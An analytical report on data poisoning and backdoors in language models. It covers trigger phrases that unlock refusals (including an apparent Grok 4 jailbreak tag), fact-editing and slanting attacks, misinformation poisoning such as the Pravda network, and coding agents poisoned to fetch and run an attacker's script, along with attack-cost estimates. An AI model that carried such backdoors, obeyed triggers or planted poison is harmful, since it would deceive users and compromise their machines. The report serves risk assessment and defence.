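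Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, the most capable it offered in that period. It says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce its usefulness for harmful hacking. An attacker who could switch those safeguards off would have had something no open-weight model then provided.

### A secret phrase that unlocks a stronger model

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to plant a backdoor in a chatbot. Developers at the time commonly taught chatbots to refuse harmful requests by having people rate pairs of answers. They used the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then trained the chatbot to produce answers that scored highly. The attacker is one of the raters. They add a secret phrase to some prompts and, for those prompts, rate the harmful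 answer above the harmless one. If the attack works, the finished chatbot will comply with any harmful request that includes the phrase, even on subjects the attacker never rated.

That generality would make the backdoor very useful to a criminal, but also makes it difficult to plant. The poison has to change the reward model's scores, and those scores then have to change the chatbot. Rando and Tramèr found that this kind of backdoor was much harder to produce with common poisoning methods than the narrower backdoors researchers had studied before.

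The opportunity has probably also narrowed since then. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that most post-training data now comes from private sources, so an attacker would need inside access to poison it. For some models, there has also been an easier way to get the same result. Bowen and colleagues removed nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals by fine-tuning it. A customer who can do that has a private copy that rarely refuses, and doesn't need to plant a trigger phrase in everyone else's copy.

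#### The Grok 4 case

The closest thing to a real unlocking phrase seems to have been an accident. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher, publishes jailbreaks on X and GitHub. According to Banerjee, xAI trained Grok 4 on X posts so full of these jailbreaks that a short tag associated with Pliny was enough to remove the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this.

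If this account is correct, it supports the previous section's argument that an attacker can use public text to backdoor a commercial model without any access to the developer. It would also be more impressive than the gibberish backdoors in the laboratory, because Zhang and colleagues could not plant this behaviour in pretraining. Their models were much smaller than Grok 4, and their attacker had not spent years posting many examples on a social network.

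But the evidence is weak. Banerjee gives no attack success rate and no comparison with similar tags unrelated to Pliny. Grok can also search X while it answers. If it found Pliny's posts that way and followed them, the case would involve retrieval or prompt injection rather than a backdoor in the weights. Someone could test this by turning search off and trying the tag many times, alongside unrelated ones.

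The accident also shows why it would be hard for such a phrase to stay valuable. Once people share it, the developer can filter it out or train the model to ignore it. To keep it working, a criminal would have to use it sparingly and tell nobody, so they couldn't sell it widely.

#### How long a phrase would be useful

A secret phrase gives its holder an advantage only until an open-weight model can do the same work. Several groups have estimated how long that takes, in slightly different ways. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined the results of several hacking tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between closed models from March and April 2026 that scored 157 and 162. The best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that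 some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the general ability of open-weight and closed models. A publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because the open-weight model had not changed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

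Hacking ability has also improved since October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, and Kimi's weights followed about five months later. Neither model completed the hardest network.

| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
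|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models since January | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

So if an attacker had planted a phrase that unlocked the best closed model from the day of its release, the advantage would last roughly half a year for hacking and more like three or four months for general work. Half a year is a long time to have the best hacking model to oneself, but it isn't long compared with the time needed to plant the phrase. An attacker who poisons pretraining data has to act well before the release and can't know whether the attempt has worked until customers get the model. The next model might not contain the backdoor.

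The lag would matter more if a state or an insider held the unlocking phrase, because either might be able to use models that the company has not released. Raschka notes that his figures exclude those models.

Even a phrase that works perfectly might not get past all of a service's safeguards. Rescorla distinguishes between training a model to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. The filters are separate programs, so a backdoor in the model doesn't affect them. The company could also still notice a suspicious customer and close the account. The phrase would be most useful for requests that the filters allow but the model refuses. That excludes the most obviously criminal requests, which a filter is most likely to catch, and many ambiguous ones, which a model may answer anyway for someone with a plausible story.

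An unlocking phrase is therefore a narrow exception to the claim that compromising a model adds nothing for attackers who run models themselves. It helps them only when their task is demanding, the closed model is well ahead of open ones, and monitoring is weak enough for them to finish the task.

### When the victim runs the model

The sums are different when an attacker wants victims to run the compromised model, because each step between publishing the model and harming someone reduces the number of victims. The expected number is

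E = N × t × s × (1 − b),

where *N* is the number of installations, *t* is the chance that an installation meets the trigger, *s* is the attack success rate, and *b* is the share of successful triggerings that other safeguards block before they do harm. This is close to the calculation in the previous section for a single target, except that it starts from installations where the backdoor is already in place and allows for defences outside the model.

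Take an altered coding model with 50,000 installations. Suppose one in 1,000 meets the trigger in a year, the attack works one time in ten, and safeguards such as restricted permissions stop half of the attacks that work. All these figures are invented. The attacker can expect

50,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 victims.

Changing one figure at a time shows how sensitive the result is:

| Assumption changed | E |
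|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Safeguards block 95% of successful attacks instead of half | 0.25 |
| The attack works 95% of the time instead of 10% | 24 |
| One installation in five meets the trigger instead of one in 1,000 | 500 |

Researchers put most of their effort into raising *s*, but in this example that can increase the total at most tenfold, because *s* can't exceed 1. The choice of trigger can change the total much more. Banerjee describes a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when it sees one obscure variable name. Only projects that contain that name are at risk, so the backdoor is easy to hide and does little damage.

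#### Why a common trigger may not help much

The estimate of 500 victims in the last row is probably too high, because a trigger that appears everywhere gives people more chances to notice the attack. Banerjee makes this criticism of his own fictional scenario, in which a coding model inserts flaws whenever it recognises American software. He thinks somebody would quite plausibly find such a backdoor before release.

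A simple extension of the formula shows how large this effect could be. Let *d* be the chance that any one encounter with the trigger leads somebody to discover the backdoor, and suppose that discovery ends the attack at once. If the encounters happen one after another, the expected number before the attack ends is

(1 − (1 − d)^(N × t)) / d,

which can never exceed 1/*d*, however many people install the model. Suppose *d* is 1%. With the rare trigger there are 50 possible encounters, of which about 40 happen before discovery, and they produce about 2 victims. With the common trigger there are 10,000 possible encounters, but on average only 100 happen. They produce 5 victims instead of 500.

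In practice, discovery doesn't stop an attack immediately. People need time to report the problem, and some never hear about it and keep using the model. Many encounters would also happen on the same day. The true figure for a common trigger would therefore be between 5 and 500, depending mostly on how quickly users learn of the problem. An attacker who can do a lot of damage in the first few hours would care much less about being discovered.

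The value of *d* also depends on what the backdoor does. A coding agent that downloads a strange program leaves traces that security software may flag. Subtly flawed code is harder to recognise as an attack, since ordinary models write flawed code too. Rescorla likewise argues that malice can be difficult to tell from error in models generally, because they already misbehave some of the time. He adds that a customer who downloads a model has no real way to verify that it behaves correctly.

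#### What else the attacker could do

The fraudster who sent 10,000 phishing emails got about 10 victims, compared with 2.5 for the backdoor. These totals aren't directly comparable, because a phishing victim may lose some money, while a backdoor victim may have an agent that can read a company's source code and passwords. For an attacker who wants that access, 2.5 victims could be a very good result.

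The more important difference is how many victims each attacker would have without the backdoor. The fraudster would still have about 10, because an ordinary model would write the emails. The other attacker might have none, if no other method reached those particular machines, and the marginal risk would then be the full 2.5. If the same effort spent on stolen passwords or fake software updates would have produced two victims, the marginal risk would be only 0.5.

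Criminals have good alternatives to compromising a model. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their account details for resale. The group was ideally placed to supply a compromised model, since customers had already installed its software and it chose which model answered them. Anthropic gives no indication that it did. The password stealer was enough, and it would have worked whether or not the model was compromised.

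Attackers can also use prompt injection to reach the same victims without compromising a model, and this has worked on a real target. The group that wanted the unreleased Claude model hid instructions where one AI company's automated testing system would read them, and the system disclosed its keys.

A backdoor is most likely to add to what an attacker can do when the victim has closed off these alternatives. A careful company might check every software package and keep its coding agent away from web pages and outside documents, which would make prompt injection much harder. If the agent's model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in the company's own everyday work, none of those precautions would keep the trigger out, and the company would have to rely on limiting what the agent can do. Rescorla recommends planning for agents as if the model itself were as malicious as possible. A company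 that followed this advice would raise *b* for every kind of attack on the agent, including attacks it had not anticipated.

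## Can poisoned models spread misinformation?

People who ask a chatbot about a war or a medicine usually can't check the answer themselves. An attacker who wants to mislead them can edit a fact in a finished model, train a model to slant whatever it writes about one subject, or fill its training text with falsehoods and hope that it repeats them. Researchers have made all three methods work to some degree in the laboratory. The main suspected case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, but researchers disagree about whether it has changed what chatbots tell people.

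### Editing one fact

In 2023 a French start-up, Mithril Security, altered an open-weight model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they used an existing editing method, ROME, which changes the weights linking a particular subject to a particular fact and leaves most of the model's other knowledge unchanged. They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name of its real developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing.

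The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin took this as a sign that benchmarks would miss such tampering, but ToxiGen is about hateful language, so a false answer about space travel would hardly affect the score. Anyone who asked the model about the moon landing would have found the problem at once, but the main difficulty for a defender is knowing which facts to ask about.

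PoisonGPT spread little misinformation. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, and Huynh thought most of them already knew about the backdoor. The page had also warned visitors that it wasn't the real EleutherAI. Mithril had a commercial reason to make the threat look large, because it was promoting its own product for proving where a model comes from.

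Later researchers tried the idea on medicine, a more serious subject. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), they planted false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, and tested the method on 1,025 facts. The attack would still only affect a hospital that chose the altered copy over the original.

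### Slanting one subject

An attacker can also mislead people without making the model state anything false. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) gives the example of a program that summarises most news articles fairly but produces a flattering summary if an article mentions a certain politician. The politician's name is the trigger, and users supply it whenever they paste in an article about that person.

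To train such a model, the attacker uses a second model that scores the sentiment of each summary. Training rewards the summariser for writing good summaries and, when the name is present, for making them positive. An article has many acceptable summaries, so the attacker only has to make the model prefer the slanted ones. The attacker doesn't need any examples of slanted writing, so the method works even for a politician or product that nobody has written about yet. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov raised their measures of slant by 20–30% while the usual accuracy scores stayed high.

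The paper also proposes detecting spin by checking whether a model treats inputs differently when they contain a suspicious name. The defender has to supply the list of names.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov imagined two uses for models poisoned to produce slanted text. In the first, a propagandist runs the model and posts its output on social media, though an ordinary model would now work just as well. In the second, a victim runs the model without knowing about the slant.

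The second use would work better for criticising a subject than for praising it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden as the subjects. Another model scored each answer for negativity from 0 to 1. The clean chatbot scored 0.13. The most effective attack aimed at criticism raised this to an average of 0.48, but no attack aimed at praise lowered it below 0.10.

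Smears look easier to plant than praise, though part of the gap arises because a chatbot that already writes warmly about everything has little room to improve on a negativity scale. A model that left out a politician's scandals might score the same as before. Das and colleagues gave their attacker full control of training, as a model's own developer would have. The two defences they tried reduced the slant, but one removed much of the model's general ability and the other needed a lot of extra computing.

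### Falsehoods in the training text

An attacker without a copy of the model has to poison its training data. In the best-known experiment on this, a medical study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues corrupted copies of The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and trained language models on them.

According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the team chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation and substituted it for 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. The resulting models gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about medical subjects the team hadn't targeted.

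When the researchers lowered the share of falsehoods in the training data to 0.001%, over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Models trained on clean text make medical mistakes too, so the increase over their error rate is more informative. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, puts the increase in harmful completions at 4.8%. Those completions were responses to adversarial prompts, so the effect on a patient with an ordinary question could be smaller.

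The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose its model by benchmark score would not have noticed the poisoning. Neither further training on example instructions nor rewording the prompts fixed the problem.

Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. The sum is easy to reconstruct:

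0.001% × 2,000,000,000,000 = 20,000,000 tokens,

or 500 tokens per article. This is the price of writing the articles. The attacker would still have to put them where a developer would collect them and keep them. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, mentions one approach, which is to hide false articles in the invisible code of web pages.

The estimate also assumes that a falsehood has to make up a fixed share of the training text. That may be right, even though Souly and colleagues needed only a near-constant number of documents for their backdoors, regardless of corpus size. A backdoor's trigger rarely appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to dilute it. But a false claim about a common drug competes with every accurate page about that drug, and a bigger corpus contains more of those pages. If so, poisoning will work best on subjects that few people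 have written about.

#### Checking answers against a medical database

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that doesn't require finding the poisoned training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. A program picks out the medical terms in the model's answer and checks whether the graph supports the connection between them. In tests, it caught 91.9% of the harmful material, and about four in five of its alarms were correct.

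The share of correct alarms would probably be lower in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 answers in 10,000 are harmful and that the check wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The check would catch about 92 harmful answers and flag 495 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in six would be correct, and a doctor might soon start to ignore them.

The graph also has to be accurate and up to date, since a sound new treatment might be missing from it. Medicine is unusual in having such a database, and there is no equivalent for disputed questions such as who is to blame for a war.

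### What survives collection and post-training

Most poisoning experiments skip the stage at which a developer collects and filters web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated what would happen to comments that an attacker posted under other people's web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. When they simulated adding poison, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then got through one open developer's filters:

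0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

Roughly one attempt in 750 would succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would need about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting software could make that many.

I̶t may take many more than that.

The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poison matters more than the number of pages, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, which would take more than 6 million attempts. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate also leaves out any spam protection that isn't visible in a page's code.

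To test whether the poison would work if it got into the training data, they pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Someone could use the same method to promote a fake product. In the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. Most of this slant had gone after post-training on clean conversations, when the preference was 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model with the same post-training.

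This result is more reassuring than those of the medical study and the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, where the poison's effects survived later training. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which one a commercial chatbot would resemble, and commercial post-training is far more extensive than the post-training in any of them.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network uses AI tools to translate and republish pro-Kremlin material on a huge scale. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab thinks the network is almost certainly trying to influence chatbots (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). It could do this by getting its pages into the web search results that chatbots use to answer questions, which is retrieval poisoning, or into the training data for new models.

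In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, asking each one four times per chatbot in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

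The choice of questions can explain part of the difference between the two figures. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own set contained five of NewsGuard's questions, five equally narrow ones and three about widely debunked claims. All 34 Pravda citations came from the ten narrow questions, which had a citation rate of about 11%. Somebody who asked only narrow questions would therefore find more Pravda citations than somebody who asked about the news.

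The study's explanation is the "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published little. If a user asks about a supposed secret laboratory that only Pravda has described, the chatbot's search will find Pravda. Data voids explain the citations well, but the false answers less well. Only 4 of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support, and Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers, while Copilot gave almost all the Pravda citations. The other false answers could have come from different websites, from training data, or from the chatbot going along with the question. The study can't distinguish between these causes, and with only 13 questions, one unusual question could shift the totals considerably.

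I'm also not persuaded that

 data voids and deliberate poisoning are rival explanations. A sensible poisoner would aim for the voids, since nothing there competes with the poison. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but reply that Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material regardless of whether Western media have covered it, and so doesn't seem to be choosing its topics that way. The network might still benefit from gaps it never looked for.

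#### What the web archive contains

Neither of these audits could show whether Pravda had changed a model's weights, because the chatbots could search the web. To look for evidence about training, DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training text. It found that the number of archived pages from Pravda's English-language site rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later.

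A single Common Crawl release has about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. A few experiments have found effects at smaller shares. If filters removed 95% of the pages, 2,000 would remain. But those pages would cover many different claims, while the poison in the experiments repeated the same lesson.

To see whether propaganda had reached a model, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. The "base" version has had no post-training, so it simply predicts what text comes next. Its training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so the test could say almost nothing about Pravda. The researchers used older propaganda instead:

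| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Web pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Many pages, but those checked had no article text | No |
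| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, distributed through Glassbridge | Yes, as readable text | Almost word for word |

Glassbridge failed because its pages load their text with a script and Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts, so the archive saved empty pages. Graf and colleagues found that poisoned web advertisements would fail in much the same way.

The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. Meta filters its data, so DFRLab is right to conclude that being in the archive doesn't guarantee that a page reaches a model. But models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so Meta could have trained on thousands of Doppelgänger articles, each included once, without the model being able to reproduce any of them. The RT article may also have reached the model through copies on other sites.

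The backdoor in the 250-document study produced gibberish rather than false claims, so DFRLab overstates the result when it cites the study as evidence that so few documents can compromise a model's answers.

### Memorising a text and believing it

When a base model continues an RT article about laboratories, it is predicting the rest of the article. Given the first line of a fact-check about the same laboratories, it might complete the fact-check just as accurately. Reciting the article shows that the text was in the training data, but not how a chatbot built from the model would answer someone who asked whether the laboratories existed. To find that out, researchers have to ask the chatbot ordinary questions and compare its answers with those of a model that wasn't trained on the article.

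In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on Facebook posts that spread a false claim during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, on corrected versions of those posts, or on unrelated text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires.

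The false claim about arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from models trained on unrelated text. Most of the questions didn't mention arson. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, which is a large share, so the experiment shows what can happen after a model learns a falsehood but gives little idea of how often that would happen on the open web.

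Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave 183 arrests. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. An auditor who searched the answers for 183 would have missed more than half of the false ones. In a follow-up experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately, and found that the phrase about arrests was enough for the model to learn the false story, even when the number beside it was the correct 24.

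A false answer doesn't always lead to a false decision, either. The same researchers trained eight models on wrong capital cities, then tested each one in a guessing game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was in a certain group of four. The program could correct one wrong answer. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96–100% of the time, but in the game, false training raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

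A corrected model can give the right answer to a direct question but still fail to use the fact. In one version of the experiment, further training on the true capitals made the models prefer the right answer at least 96% of the time, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Clean models with the same extra training scored 88.4%. When the original false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected models did nearly as well as before. Developers therefore can't rely on direct questions alone to check that a correction has worked.

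### State media as accidental poison

The best evidence that slanted text on the web affects commercial models comes from a study of Chinese state media and involves no known attacker. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public training dataset for text matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

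The researchers then gave an open-weight model extra training on text from state media. With 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained model called the country a democracy, according to the team's article in Good Authority. The researchers advise caution about this experiment because the most recent training data influences a model most, and real developers mix state media with other data.

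The team compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters who didn't know which was which found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and language differs from place to place in many ways besides censorship. But it fits with the training experiment, and Messing (2026), a co-author, found the same pattern when he repeated the tests on newer models.

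The team has no evidence that any government did this to influence AI. Censorship and state newspapers are much older than chatbots, so this isn't data poisoning by the definition used here. But it suggests that shifting a commercial model's politics by this route might take a good deal more than 40,000 pages in English.

### Compared with ordinary propaganda

A propagandist can already use an ordinary model to write thousands of posts, and can control their wording and publish them the day before an election. Poisoning a model would be worth the effort only if it reached people those posts don't.

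A poisoned model's main advantage for spreading misinformation is that it hides the source. A reader of RT can see that it is RT, but that label is gone when a chatbot gives the same account. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the *Nature* paper's warning that this process "severs information and opinion from their source". The false claim also arrives in a private conversation, as an answer to something the user wanted to know. Nobody else sees that answer, whereas on social media other people can reply to a false post and the platform can remove the account behind it.

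The poisoner, however, gives up nearly all control. Graf and colleagues describe the attacker's influence as "indirect and probabilistic", because site owners and AI developers decide what gets into the training data. The story can also change along the way, as the arson figures did. Timing is an even bigger problem, because pages that Pravda published in 2025 can't affect a model whose training data ended in 2023, and propaganda about an election will usually be too late for any model that voters are using. Search avoids that delay, so a propagandist in a hurry would do better with retrieval poisoning, although an AI company can block the offending sites as soon as it notices them.

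Poisoning is also more likely to succeed on subjects with little competing text, but these are generally subjects that few people ask about. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 10 million users. If one in 100 asks about a major war, and poisoning adds a false claim to one answer in 1,000, the attack will mislead at most 100 people. If one in 100,000 asks about an obscure laboratory, and poisoning changes 40% of the answers, it will mislead at most 40. A single successful social media post could reach more people than either attack.

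The poisoner would struggle to find out whether the campaign had worked. They could question each new chatbot, but a false answer might have come from somebody else's pages. No study described here measured whether users believed the models' answers. The people running the campaign may not mind this uncertainty. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a Western report about poisoned chatbots would help them do so.

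Poisoning may also cost a network like Pravda almost nothing extra, because it already publishes the pages for search engines and human readers. Any effect on future models is likely to be largest in languages with little text online, where Graf and colleagues expect that an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the training data.

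## Can backdoored coding assistants and agents open computers to attack?

A coding model's output can do harm when a computer runs it, whereas a chatbot's false answer about a war does harm only if somebody believes it. The model's code may become part of a program that thousands of people use, or it may run directly on the command line of the machine the model is working on.

A compromised model could open computers to attack in two ways. It could write code with a security flaw, which causes harm only after a programmer accepts the code, the program goes into use, and an attacker finds a copy and breaks in through the flaw. If the model works as an agent, it could instead run the attacker's command itself, with whatever access its user has given it. Running a command takes seconds and needs no separate break-in. Planting a flaw is slower and less certain to work, but the victims can include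 people who have never used an AI tool.

### Models that write insecure code

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster and colleagues (2021) got code-completion tools to suggest weak encryption settings by adding poisoned files to the public code that the tools learned from. Those files contained the insecure code, so a defender could search for it. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani and colleagues, 2024) avoided this detection by leaving the telltale word out of the poisoned files. The model learned only to copy a word from the surrounding text into a certain place in the code, and text in the victim's file later supplied the missing word.

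One person can now aim such an attack at a single project with about $30 of computing. Mada trained each of five open-weight models to fix security bugs correctly and to add a line that printed a harmless message if the file belonged to the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The trigger was the general look of kernel code, so it contained no secret word to search for. Across 613 kernel tasks and 328 others, all five models added the line to every kernel fix and to nothing else, and the fixes were still correct.

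That perfect score makes the attack look stronger than it is, because inserting the same line every time is much easier to learn than writing a real vulnerability, which has to fit the code around it. Kernel maintainers also read patches closely, and one of them would probably ask about an unexplained message in the middle of a function. Mada works for AISLE, which sells security tools to companies that run their own models, so the company has a commercial interest in the threat. *Poison with Style*, whose model wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time, is better evidence that a backdoor can produce real flaws.

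### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. Its answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time without such a mention. The share rose to 27.2% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

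Tibet had nothing to do with the programming task, so the word worked like a trigger, though a very weak one. At the baseline rate, about seven in ten of the flawed programs for Tibet would have been flawed anyway. A customer would need to check roughly 400 programs that mentioned Tibet and 400 that didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in flaw rates.

CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. Its researchers thought it more plausible that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line had inadvertently made it behave worse on related subjects. A saboteur would normally want a much higher success rate, and would risk discovery by publishing the weights for anyone to test. But a saboteur who wanted deniability might accept an effect this small. The rates alone can't show whether the effect was intended, and nothing else about the case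 shows that anyone tampered with the model.

The 19% baseline may matter more to ordinary attackers than the increase. Plenty of flawed AI-written code already exists, and ordinary models can help attackers find it. With a deliberate backdoor, an attacker would also know in advance what the flaw is and what kind of program contains it.

### Agents that run the attacker's command

Hu and colleagues provide the most complete test of whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight family. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, training them on example conversations and commands, pairs of better and worse answers, and finally shell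 tasks with reinforcement learning. The attack aimed to make the agents run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and executes it.

Hu and colleagues had Claude write the poisoned documents, which covered 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles, such as forum answers and changelogs. Each document stated the link between trigger and command as if it were an ordinary technical fact. These documents worked far better than the imitation conversations that Zhang and colleagues had used. With a naturally occurring trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.7% with the documents and 3.2% with the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief.

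The natural trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company, which might well appear in requests from people who work there. The planted trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. These are the results at the end of training, averaged over three runs:

| Model size | Natural trigger, 32 attempts | Natural trigger, one attempt | Planted trigger, 32 attempts | Planted trigger, one attempt |
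|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figures come from the columns with 32 attempts, where one success in 32 tries at the same request is enough. Real users would be making different requests, and the difference matters for the planted trigger. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

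1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%.

The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a few requests, while about nine requests in ten never produced the command. The single-attempt rate is better for estimating how many victims an attacker would get. At 50.9%, the natural trigger would still be very dangerous.

Hu and colleagues also tested the two triggers on different kinds of request. They tested the natural trigger on requests to set something up on a computer, where downloading and running a script is normal. For the planted trigger, they used unrelated shell tasks and removed any that involved downloading or installing. Some of the gap between 50.9% and 1.8% may therefore come from the difference in requests.

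Their checks for false alarms also used ordinary shell tasks, on which the poisoned models almost never produced the command and clean models never did. A stricter check would have used the same setup requests without the company's name. As tested, the poisoned models may have learned to run the attacker's script during setup work in general, which would give the attacker more victims and make the backdoor easier to find.

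The researchers searched the models' replies for the command and did not count infected machines. In a sample of the commands, another model judged that 98.5% of those from the natural trigger would have worked if run.

### From 4 billion parameters to a frontier model

A poison share of 0.1% sounds small, but it came to 100 million tokens in 500,000 documents. That is more than 200 times as much text as the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with a single training run for each:

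| Poisoned documents | Model size | Trigger | 32 attempts | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 4 billion | Planted | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | Planted | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | Planted | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | Planted | 20.8% | 2.2% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion | Natural | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 4 billion | Natural | 0% | 0% |

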